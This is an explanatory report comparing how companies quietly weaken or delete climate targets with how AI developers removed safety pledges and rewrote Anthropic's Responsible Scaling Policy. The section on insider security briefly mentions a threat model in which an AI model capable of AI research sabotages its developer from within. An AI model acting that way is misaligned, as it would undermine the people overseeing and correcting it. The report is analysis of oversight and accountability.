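In the study, targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to publish environmental information, although one would expect such rules to make disappearances rarer. They disappeared at 256 of the 750 companies in those countries (34%), compared with 64 of the 291 companies elsewhere (22%).

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Disclosure rules may attract scrutiny that makes admitting a missed target more damaging for a company than letting the target disappear. The researchers compare this to companies leaving the stock market to escape financial regulation. Alternatively, companies in countries without such rules may find it easier to exaggerate their progress, in which case some of the achievements they report would be overstated.

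The counts give little support to the idea that disclosure rules make companies go silent about their climate targets. If they did, companies that fell short should have been more likely to let their targets disappear, rather than admit failure, where disclosure was mandatory. But among companies that did not report success, targets disappeared at nearly the same rate with mandatory disclosure (79%) as without it (77%). The larger difference was in reported success, which was 57% with mandatory disclosure and 71% without. Companies without mandatory disclosure may have exaggerated their progress, or more of them may have met their targets.

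Replaced targets may also account for part of the gap. In South Korea, targets disappeared at 26 of 46 companies, the highest rate among the larger countries in the sample, and Hyundai cited its government's climate goals as one reason for changing its target. If a new national policy leads many companies to replace their targets at once, disappearances will be more common in countries with active climate policies, which are also likely to have disclosure rules. The study found that disappearances were more common in countries with carbon pricing, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

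A comparison between countries can't separate these possibilities, and this one is especially limited because American companies appear to make up 74% of the group without mandatory environmental disclosure. The researchers used a classification of disclosure laws from an earlier version of *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* by Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2026). (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) It lists the United States among the countries without a full mandate, and the company counts add up only if the 215 American companies are in that group. The comparison is therefore largely between the United States and the rest of the world, which differ in many ways besides disclosure law. Targets disappeared at almost the same rate, 22%, among the other 76 companies in the group, so the pattern may not be purely American, though 76 companies are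 too few to be sure.

The classification also combines strong rules with weak ones. Of the 38 countries that Krueger and colleagues list as having full mandates, 19 let a company withhold information if it explains why. The difference seems to matter to investors. Krueger and colleagues found that shares became easier to trade after a country introduced a mandate, and that the improvement was about 50% larger where companies did not have this option.

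Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the working paper that even a strict mandate may not mention emission targets. The United Kingdom is a more useful case because it has required companies to disclose their scope 1 and 2 emissions since 2013. Of the 105 British companies in the sample, three reported missing their targets and 33 had targets that disappeared. This kind of rule gives readers the emissions figure they need to check a target, but it doesn't require the company to say whether it met the target.

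## Climate targets that are rewritten or withdrawn

Jiang and colleagues could see that a target had disappeared from CDP's questionnaire, but they usually couldn't tell whether the company had replaced it. Finding out requires reading the company's own documents year by year. Researchers at Harvard have done this for companies listed in the United States and found that most companies with a target change it before it falls due.

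### The Salata database

The Salata Institute Corporate Climate Targets Database covers the 2,986 US-listed companies that made up the Russell 3000 share index in June 2023. The index represents about 98% of the US stock market by value. Aldy and colleagues collected every target these companies announced in annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports between 2000 and 2024. Harvard released an interactive version of the database in September 2026, and the Salata Institute's *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026) describes it as a way to see how pledges have changed over time.

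A statement counts as a measurable target if it meets the four conditions described earlier. Aldy and colleagues separately record vaguer statements, such as a plan to set a target in future. The four conditions do not cover how firmly a company commits itself, so "we will cut emissions by 30% by 2030" and "we aim to cut emissions by 30% by 2030" both qualify. A company can therefore switch from the first wording to the second without lowering its target in the database.

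Research assistants read the documents and recorded each company's targets. For some companies, two assistants did this separately, without knowing that the work was being duplicated, and then settled their differences. A quality controller compared each recorded target with the original report and searched again wherever the assistants had found nothing. The team also checked its entries against CDP, SBTi and other lists. It then had large language models build a second database from the same kinds of documents, and a person reviewed every mismatch. Finally, the team emailed each of the nearly 3,000 companies its own entries and asked for corrections.

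### What the 83% counts

*Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of companies that had announced at least one emission target had revised a target before its target year. About 15% of the revisions raised the level of ambition, 42% lowered it and 44% kept it the same (figures sum to 101% because of rounding).

The 83% includes companies that only ever made their targets stricter, so it is not a rate of retreat. It also covers up to 25 years, and a company with several targets has many chances to change one.

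Multiplying 83% by 42% does not show that 35% of companies weakened a target. That would be correct if every company in the 83% had made exactly one revision. But suppose 83 out of 100 companies made three revisions each, for a total of 249, of which about 105 lowered the target. Those 105 could all come from 35 companies that weakened their targets every time, or they could include at least one from each of the 83 companies.

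Aldy and colleagues classify revisions by the level of the target and not by its date, so their percentages don't show whether a new date made a target harder or easier to meet. The electric utility AEP kept its target of an 80% emissions cut but moved the date from 2050 to 2030, which made the target much harder to meet. PepsiCo kept its net zero target but gave itself more time by moving the date from 2040 to 2050.

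Aldy and colleagues write that companies commonly chose to "advance the target year", especially when they kept the level the same. This could mean bringing the date forward or pushing it back. If companies mostly brought it forward, many of the 44% were improvements, but if they mostly pushed it back, the share of revisions that weakened a target in some way could be as high as 86%.

A smaller target cut isn't always a retreat. If a company in 2020 had replaced a target of cutting emissions 80% by 2050 with one of 50% by 2030, the new target would have demanded more over the next decade, because steady progress toward the old one would have required only a 27% cut by 2030. Conversely, some companies in the database adopted deeper cuts with longer timelines, which looks more ambitious but postpones the date when anyone can judge the result.

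A company may revise a target for ordinary reasons, such as the sale of a large division. A July 2026 report on top American companies, covered in Carbon Pulse's *Top US companies must navigate climate-target recalibration with care* (2026), cautioned that recalibrated targets are not automatically rollbacks. The percentages also don't separate changes announced in a press release from those made without comment, so they can't show how common quiet weakening is.

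An analysis by the accounting firm PwC is much more favourable. According to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*, PwC examined more than 4,000 companies that report to CDP and found that 37% had raised their ambition, 16% had scaled back and the rest had kept their commitments. About 70% of the companies that changed their ambition therefore raised it, whereas in the Salata database about 26% of the revisions that changed a target's level raised it.

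Part of the gap arises because one source counts companies and the other counts revisions, and PwC's sample is global. Companies that choose to answer CDP's questionnaire may also be more committed than those that don't. The Salata figures seem the better guide for American companies, since Aldy and colleagues didn't rely on voluntary answers. But the figures cover a quarter of a century and can't show whether weakening has become more common recently.

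According to Salvador, 1,135 companies in the database had a climate target in 2023, but only 1,056 had one a year later, a drop of 7%. Some companies probably withdrew their targets. Others may have reached their target year without setting a new target, or disappeared in a merger. The database follows the companies that were in the index in June 2023, so newly listed companies don't replace the ones that leave. The drop of 79 companies is also a net figure, so more than 79 may have lost their targets while others adopted their first.

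### Ways to weaken a target

A company can make a target easier to meet while keeping its most quotable number. For example, a manufacturer might have emitted 80 units of greenhouse gas in 2015 and 100 in 2020, and promised to halve its total emissions from the 2015 level by 2030. Its limit for 2030 would be 40 units. The table shows how much it could emit after various edits to the target, assuming that 30% of its emissions fall in scopes 1 and 2.

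| Edit | New promise | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Halve total emissions from 2015 by 2030 | 40 |
| Range in place of a number | Cut them by 40–50% | 48 |
| New base year | Halve them from 2020 | 50 |
| Later date | Halve them by 2035 | 60, on a steady path from 2020 |
| Intensity in place of absolute | Halve emissions per product | 60, if output is 50% higher than in 2015 |
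| Narrower scope | Halve scope 1 and 2 emissions | 82, if scope 3 stays at its 2020 level |
| Added condition | Halve them "subject to policy support" | No limit, if the support doesn't come |

All of these edits except the range keep the word "halve", so a reader who remembers only that the company promised to halve its emissions would not notice those edits.

A later target date also lets a company emit more in total. A company that cut its emissions in a straight line from 2025 to zero in 2050 would emit two-thirds more in total than if it reached zero in 2040. A ten-year delay like PepsiCo's permits roughly this increase, though few companies cut emissions in a straight line.

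A company can choose a base year that serves two audiences. Aldy and colleagues suggest that a large percentage cut appeals to people who care about the environment, while a high starting level reassures people who worry about the cost. They note that governments do the same in climate negotiations and that nobody has yet studied the practice closely among companies.

American companies have generally moved away from intensity targets. These made up roughly half of all emission targets in 2010, but by 2024 more than three-quarters of targets were absolute. About a quarter of the companies that had announced an intensity target later announced an absolute one. Finnair moved in the opposite direction from these American companies with its 2033 goal.

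Conditions are harder to assess because some companies include them from the start, as Constellation Energy did when it made its target conditional on policy support. Readers can then see what the target depends on. A company that adds a condition to an existing target keeps the number and the date but gains a new justification for missing them.

Companies can also remove an interim target and keep the final goal. More than 85% of the companies in the Salata database with long-term net zero targets also have an interim target, often for 2030. Without one, decades can pass before anyone can say that a company has missed its 2050 goal.

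### How companies gave notice

Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, describes six companies that weakened or dropped climate targets and where each disclosed the change. Tatlow is the data lead at the Net Zero Tracker, which follows net zero pledges by governments and large companies and whose partners include NewClimate Institute. The table adds PepsiCo's change, which Aldy and colleagues describe, and is ordered roughly from the most visible disclosure to the least.

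| Company | Old target | New target | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PepsiCo | Net zero by 2040 | Net zero by 2050 | Press release saying that it "refines" its goals |
| Volvo Cars | 75% cut by 2030 | 65–75% cut by 2030 | Press release calling the change an adjustment |
| Tractor Supply | Several climate targets | None | Last of five points in a news report |
| Shell | Cut carbon intensity by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | 15–20% by 2030, nothing for 2035 | Small print on page 49 of a report, with the old targets |
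| UBS | Target for 2025 | Target for 2035 | Page 44 of a report, as a target "replaced" |
| HSBC | Net zero in operations, travel and supply chain by 2030 | 40% cut by 2030, net zero by 2050 | Web page saying that it had "revisited" the target |
| Wells Fargo | Scope 3 targets | None | Drop-down menu on a web page, marked "Discontinued" |

All seven companies in the table made their changes public somewhere, although Tatlow's subtitle refers to targets that change "without anyone noticing". Volvo Cars, a separate company from the truck maker Volvo Group, announced its weaker target in a press release. It called the change an "adjustment", but this is still an open withdrawal in the sense used here. Tractor Supply, an American chain of farm and garden shops, was also open about its decision, saying that it would "withdraw our carbon emission goals". Tatlow objects that this statement was not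 in the company's sustainability reports, where someone tracing the target later would look for it.

Shell's case is less clear. Its old target was already an intensity target, covering emissions per unit of energy sold, and the new range lets the company claim success with a 15% cut. Few people read the small print on page 49, but those who did could see exactly what had changed because Shell printed the previous targets for comparison. Finnair provided no such comparison in 2020.

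UBS and HSBC chose vaguer words. A company can revisit a target and keep it, so readers could not tell from "revisited" that HSBC had delayed its net zero date from 2030 to 2050. The bank now promises to cut the emissions covered by that target by 40% by 2030.

Wells Fargo's wording, by contrast, was clear but hard to find. Tatlow counts "discontinued" as neutral language, but a reader could tell from it that the targets had ended. The change was also larger than it may sound, because a bank's scope 3 emissions include those of the companies it lends to, which are usually far greater than the emissions from its own offices.

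None of these seven changes was as quiet as those of BlackRock and Vanguard, which reportedly deleted climate goals from their websites without saying so. Tatlow's examples come from changes that the Net Zero Tracker's staff and volunteers found. A list made this way will tend to miss companies that left no notice, so it probably makes corporate practice look more open than it is.

### What companies give as the reason

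Some companies attribute a retreat to government policy. The French oil company TotalEnergies indicated in 2026 that it would not go ahead with a net zero transition plan. According to Aldy and colleagues, its reason was that current public policies are not enough to deliver the cuts needed to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. Constellation had written much the same condition into its target at the start, so it could cite the original wording instead of announcing a change of plan, as TotalEnergies had to.

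Walmart warned in its 2025 report that it would probably miss its emission target for that year, but it did not change the target. It too wrote that progress toward net zero depends partly on others, including governments.

These explanations are partly plausible. An electricity supplier can't easily reach zero emissions if the grid lacks the power lines for wind and solar energy, and many net zero targets were set when American policy was more favourable. Aldy and colleagues found that adoption rose sharply soon after the Biden administration announced a national goal of net zero by 2050, which the Trump administration has since dropped. But companies that set 25-year targets knew that governments would change, and most did not say at the time that their promises depended on who won elections.

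### Banks and the end of their alliance

The Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found that more of the world's 50 largest listed companies were weakening or dropping emission targets than strengthening them. Most of the targets that were weakened or dropped were changed after the start of 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

In the wider count of targets, the share of American companies with a net zero target fell only from 52% to 51% in a year. Among companies worldwide with net zero targets, the share that had a plan for meeting them rose from 69% to 78%. A company that drops its 2030 milestone or narrows the emissions its target covers still counts as having a net zero target, so these figures are compatible with companies weakening their commitments. The 50 largest companies, which attract the most political attention, may also be retreating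 while others carry on.

In addition to their own pledges, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance jointly promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative had convened the alliance in 2021. The six largest American banks, including Wells Fargo, left in December 2024 and January 2025, and HSBC and UBS followed in summer 2025. That October, the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body, and it stopped operating, although its guidance for setting targets remained available.

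Many of the banks that left the alliance said they would continue their climate work independently, and leaving did not cancel their own targets. But they no longer had a commitment to an outside body. The alliance's membership list had also made each departure easy to see, and journalists reported them one by one. There has been no such list since October 2025, so a bank that gives up its targets now may only edit a page on its own website.

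In 2026, the Transition Pathway Initiative Centre at the London School of Economics reviewed 36 of the world's largest banks and found that they had reduced their climate ambition overall in the past three years (Sustainability Online, *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments*, 2026). Some had cancelled commitments, targets and policies.

In 2026, no bank in the review set a new 2030 target for any industry it finances. This is weaker evidence of retreat than the cancellations. With four years left, a bank setting its first target for steel or shipping might reasonably choose 2035. But few of the banks' existing targets covered coal, chemicals, food or diversified mining, so the banks still had plenty of industries left to set targets for.

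## AI safety pledges removed from company websites

AI developers publish many of their safety pledges on their own websites, where they can edit them at any time. Since January 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each removed a pledge from a web page, and OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. Outsiders noticed all four changes. Anthropic later put its text back.

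### Anthropic's list of White House commitments

In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a page listing its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the page contained 72 promises from the previous 16 months, a period that began in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments. The list is now in the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. In a post launching the hub, Anthropic wrote of its "commitment to raising the bar on transparency".

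By early March 2025 the White House commitments were missing from the page. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' policies, reported the removal on X. The missing promises included sharing information about AI risks across the industry and researching bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The page had been online for only about 100 days when that article appeared on 6 March, so the deletion went unnoticed for no longer than that.

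Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread that "this isn't a change in substance", that Anthropic was "working on a fix", and that it continued to follow the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional. The promised fix suggests a mistake, but Clark doesn't explicitly call it one in the quoted words.

Anthropic restored the text. A copy of the page dated 28 August lists the White House commitments fourth out of eight sets (Anthropic, 2025), so the restoration took less than six months, and possibly much less.

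A second copy of the page, from Anthropic (2024), contains the same list. It is dated 19 November 2024 but must have been edited later, because it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. The copy could come from the last weeks before the deletion or from after the restoration, so it isn't a reliable baseline and doesn't help to date either event.

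The August copy also can't show that the entry stayed on the page. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still ends most topics with a note of related commitments, such as the Seoul commitments or a G7 code of conduct. None of these notes mentions the 2023 White House pledge, so readers can't tell which of Anthropic's practices are supposed to fulfil it. The omission isn't a sign of a new retreat, because the notes in both older copies leave the pledge out too.

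Anthropic now offers one archived copy of the page for each half-year since January 2025. The copies are useful for tracing a pledge, but a deletion that lasted a few weeks could easily fall between them.

President Trump had taken office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which may explain the timing of the removal. However, the companies had intended the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) to last until regulation replaced them, whoever was president, and Clark did not claim that the promises had lapsed.

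Two facts count against the political explanation. Anthropic left its commitments on AI-generated sexual images on the page, although it had made those to the Biden White House too. It also restored the deleted text while Trump was still president. A clumsy redesign would explain both, and so would a deliberate deletion that Anthropic reversed because somebody noticed.

Clark's claim about conduct is harder to check. Anthropic names outside organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, and they could confirm the testing. Few people outside Anthropic and its competitors can see how much it tells them about risks.

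### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, which its customers must follow, banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy barred customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others". It still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm, but omitted the words "military and warfare".

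The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days after it happened. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, hardly anyone had noticed it before then. The Decoder published screenshots that confirm the old and new wording.

OpenAI disclosed the change to the page in its changelog. The 10 January entry described the update as clearer and as giving "more service-specific guidance", as Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* noted. This description was true, because OpenAI had rewritten the whole document, but a customer who relied on the changelog would not have learned that a ban had ended.

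OpenAI's explanation soon changed. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". OpenAI told Engadget that it was already working with DARPA.

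Under the second explanation, the edit did more than improve the style. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons. That includes much of what an army does, such as paperwork, planning and logistics. Palazzolo's examples were writing software and helping analysts interpret data.

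Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the military risks of AI systems, said the old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Warfare is often legal, so a customer can comply with the law while doing military work that OpenAI used to forbid.

The old ban may have had little effect. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. It also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform which suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. If OpenAI was tolerating this, the edit brought its written policy closer to its practice. Danone did something similar when it stopped calling Evian carbon neutral, though it was dropping a doubtful claim about itself, while OpenAI dropped a limit on what its customers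 could do.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Defense Department. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

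The promise appeared in a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which Google removed on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg's screenshots of the old page show that it ruled out "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", including weapons (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The page also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

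An outsider could have tested Google's old promise against a single contract, because a contract to build a weapon would have broken it. The new promise is about procedure, so Google could build a targeting system without breaking it, as long as the company supervised the work in a way it considered appropriate.

Journalists noticed the removal within hours. Google had published a blog post that day with a section on updating its principles, and a spokesperson sent Bloomberg the post when it asked about the missing passage. In the post, Google argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, pointed out that the post didn't highlight the removal, but EPIC wrote that Google had "announced an overhaul" of its principles.

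Both descriptions are fair. Google announced its new principles but didn't say what it had removed from the old ones. Shell told readers more by printing its old climate targets for comparison.

*Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. This hints at a political motive, but Google also had a commercial one. OpenAI had opened the way to its own military work a year before, under a different president, and Google's pledge prevented it from pursuing contracts that a competitor now could.

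### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

American nonprofits must describe their mission every year in a public tax return. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return was shorter than before. OpenAI had previously aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The tax return became public in November 2025, and the change attracted attention about three months later, in February 2026, compared with two days for the removal of the military ban.

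Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return, a stronger claim than Ebrahim's. Readers can check it because Willison (2026), a software developer, copied the mission statements from the returns for 2016 to 2024 into a public file that shows each edit. Willison also explains that the wording matters more than a slogan would because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

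OpenAI made the edit as it converted into a more conventional business, which explains why it also removed the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return. Deleting that phrase made the statement more accurate, because the company needs to pay its investors. The conversion doesn't explain the removal of "safely" in the same way.

That edit may also have a fairly innocent explanation. Since 2018, OpenAI's public charter has described the mission without "safely", in almost the same words as the new return, so whoever filled in the form may have used the familiar sentence. The charter discusses safety at length elsewhere. The edit is poor evidence that OpenAI became less careful, particularly as a mission statement doesn't commit a company to any specific test or safeguard. However, it did remove a word that a regulator or court might have cited.

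### What happened to the military bans

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. By June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, all four were seeking defence partnerships.

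OpenAI and Google each removed a restriction and then moved into the business it had restricted, which makes their edits hard to read as mere tidying. Anthropic, however, still restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though the institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements".

The index doesn't include the old and new wording for Anthropic and Meta or how they announced the change, so it isn't enough to tell whether they retreated quietly. It does show the risk of watching only one page. Anthropic's hub has sections on elections, child safety and terrorist content but none on military customers. Someone who checked the hub every day would have noticed that the White House commitments were missing, before they came back, but wouldn't have learned there about the reversal on military work.

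The table classifies the cases by the two questions of conduct and notice.

| Case | Did conduct change? | Did the company say so? | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's White House commitments, by March 2025 | No known change | Only after a watchdog noticed, when it denied any change | Greenhushing, if the removal was deliberate and the denial true |
| OpenAI's military ban, January 2024 | Yes, it worked with DARPA and later sought defence partnerships | Its changelog mentioned a clearer text but no lost ban | Quiet weakening |
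| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | Yes, it was seeking defence partnerships by 2026 | It announced new principles but didn't highlight the lost pledge | Quiet withdrawal |
| OpenAI's mission, return for 2024 | The wording is too general to tell | It filed the form, which the public can read | Quiet weakening |
| Military bans at Anthropic and Meta, 2024–2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI and Google get different labels because OpenAI kept a ban on weapons and Google did not. A reader who treats Google's principles as a single pledge, with the weapons passage as one part, could reasonably call Google's change a weakening too.

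The table also makes the answers about conduct look more precise than they are. Seeking a defence partnership would have conflicted with OpenAI's old ban on all military use, but not necessarily with Google's pledge, which covered weapons and surveillance but allowed other work with armed forces.

### How far the climate parallel goes

AI companies and financial firms both dropped promises that had suited an earlier political climate. Google and Anthropic removed AI safety pledges from their websites within about two months of Trump's return to office. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance that same winter, and BlackRock and Vanguard had deleted climate goals from their websites during an earlier Republican backlash.

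But politics explains at most half of the four deletions. OpenAI dropped its military ban a year before Trump returned, and its mission statement changed along with its corporate structure. Asset managers were under pressure from politicians who disliked their climate goals, whereas OpenAI and Google stood to gain the military, with its enormous budget, as a customer. A weapons pledge costs a company the money it could have earned from that work, and the cost rises as its models become more useful to armies.

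AI companies describe changes to their safety pledges in the same vague language that other companies use for changes to their environmental commitments. OpenAI said it had made its policy "clearer" and Google said it was "updating" its principles, much as PepsiCo used the word "refines" and HSBC used "revisited".

Jiang and colleagues could calculate how often climate targets disappeared because the companies in their study all answered the same questionnaire. AI safety pledges are harder to count. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and nobody has a complete list of what they have promised. Anthropic alone had listed 72 promises by November 2024. Calculating a proper rate would require tracking each of those, and the equivalent promises at every other developer, from year to year. Four deletions that outsiders happened to find can't show whether such retreats are common.

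AI pledges also lack an annual measure like tonnes of emissions. Jiang and colleagues could still check some of the vanished climate targets against the companies' reported emissions, but there is no similar figure for a promise to share information about risks or do research on bias. Military work is a partial exception because companies and governments often announce contracts. However, they may disclose little about what the model will do, and secrecy rules can keep the rest hidden for years.

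A promise never to build weapons has no deadline at which someone can ask for the result, as a climate target does. Outsiders can only compare the company's conduct with the text of the promise. They therefore lose more when that text is removed than when a climate target is, because the target leaves an emissions figure they can still check.

AI companies have found it harder to remove pledges unnoticed. The press seems to have missed the disappearance of the climate targets altogether, while reporters noticed Google's change within hours and OpenAI's within two days. Because there are so few AI companies, a small group can watch most of the important pages. The Midas Project does this with a dashboard called Watchtower, which it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But the quick discoveries all involved prominent web pages. The change in OpenAI's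 tax return took months to attract attention, and an edit to a less prominent document at a less famous company might never be noticed.

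## AI safety frameworks rewritten from version to version

Anthropic, the first AI developer to publish a frontier safety framework, released nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists them all and still showed 3.4 as the newest in November 2026. Anyone can compare two versions of the RSP, whereas reporters needed screenshots to show what Google had deleted from its AI principles. Anthropic also keeps a changelog, so readers can check how much it disclosed each time it weakened the policy.

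Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels cover more capable models and require stricter safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.

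The table lists four changes that made the policy less demanding. The changelog entries come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The last column shows whether, in May 2026, Anthropic's page of versions linked to a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | What Anthropic weakened | Changelog | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Limits on when competitors' conduct excuses weaker safeguards | Not mentioned among the "most notable changes" | No |
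| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Stated, with a reason | No |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by insiders | Stated, with a reason | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause | "Comprehensive rewrite", with a link to an announcement | No |

### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic (2023) defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left the higher levels for later, because nobody had yet built models that would need them. It promised "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each level after that. Elsewhere it specified that, before first training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the dangerous capabilities that called for ASL-4 and the tests for early signs of them. That way, Anthropic would never have to write the rules for a model it had already built and wanted to sell.

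Anthropic's changelog records the end of this promise under version 2.1, although a spokesperson later pointed to version 2.0, which had redefined the levels five months earlier. In the changelog entry, Anthropic said openly that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In a shorter note on its web page, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

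The change attracted attention on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. That day Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy still did not define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the policy did define the capability thresholds. Version 2.1 had added two, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Obsolete answered that the tests for warning signs were still missing.

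Anthropic had kept roughly half of the original promise. It never set out the ASL-4 safeguards in detail, and in February 2026 it described its higher levels as "largely undefined". The word "quietly" in Obsolete's headline is only partly fair. As Obsolete acknowledged in an update, a redline linked from Anthropic's page did discuss the change, but the page itself left it out, so readers had to open a PDF to learn about it.

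### The insiders that the security standard covers

ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. Until May 2025, the only employees Anthropic did not have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers staff with access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3.

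Anthropic disclosed this change more fully than the others. It published a redline, gave its reasons in the changelog, and called the change "a minor revision" on its web page. It argued that someone trying to make a bioweapon was more likely to trick the model into helping than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. It also argued that the main danger from a model that could do AI research was that it might sabotage Anthropic from within, which did not generally depend on theft either.

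Whether the change was minor depends partly on how many employees have this access, which outsiders don't know. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outside criminals, who often break into a company through an employee's account. Anthropic's argument is less convincing for AI research than for biological weapons, since a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

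The timing suggests that Anthropic's security fell short of the older standard, because otherwise it had little reason to narrow the standard a week before applying it. No public evidence settles this, and Anthropic may have met the old standard but found it too burdensome to maintain. A company that narrows the scope of a climate target just before the deadline raises the same doubt. It can then report success, and only readers who have the old wording can tell that the target became easier to meet.

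### The end of the commitment to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. A footnote in the policy added that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so.

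Anthropic allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state that was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In version 2.0 it replaced this with a much broader exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the new version, described the idea behind the change as fine and quoted the old and new clauses, so some readers knew of the change at once.

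Anthropic listed eleven changes in its changelog for version 2.0 but did not mention the broader exception. In the same entry, it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Of all Anthropic's edits to the policy, the broader exception best fits the definition of quiet weakening. A competitor with weaker safeguards was always likely, even if a rogue state on the brink of catastrophe never appeared. From October 2024, Anthropic's commitment to pause therefore depended on what its competitors did.

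In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, are now among the recommendations.

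In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one competitor that lacks strong safety measures.

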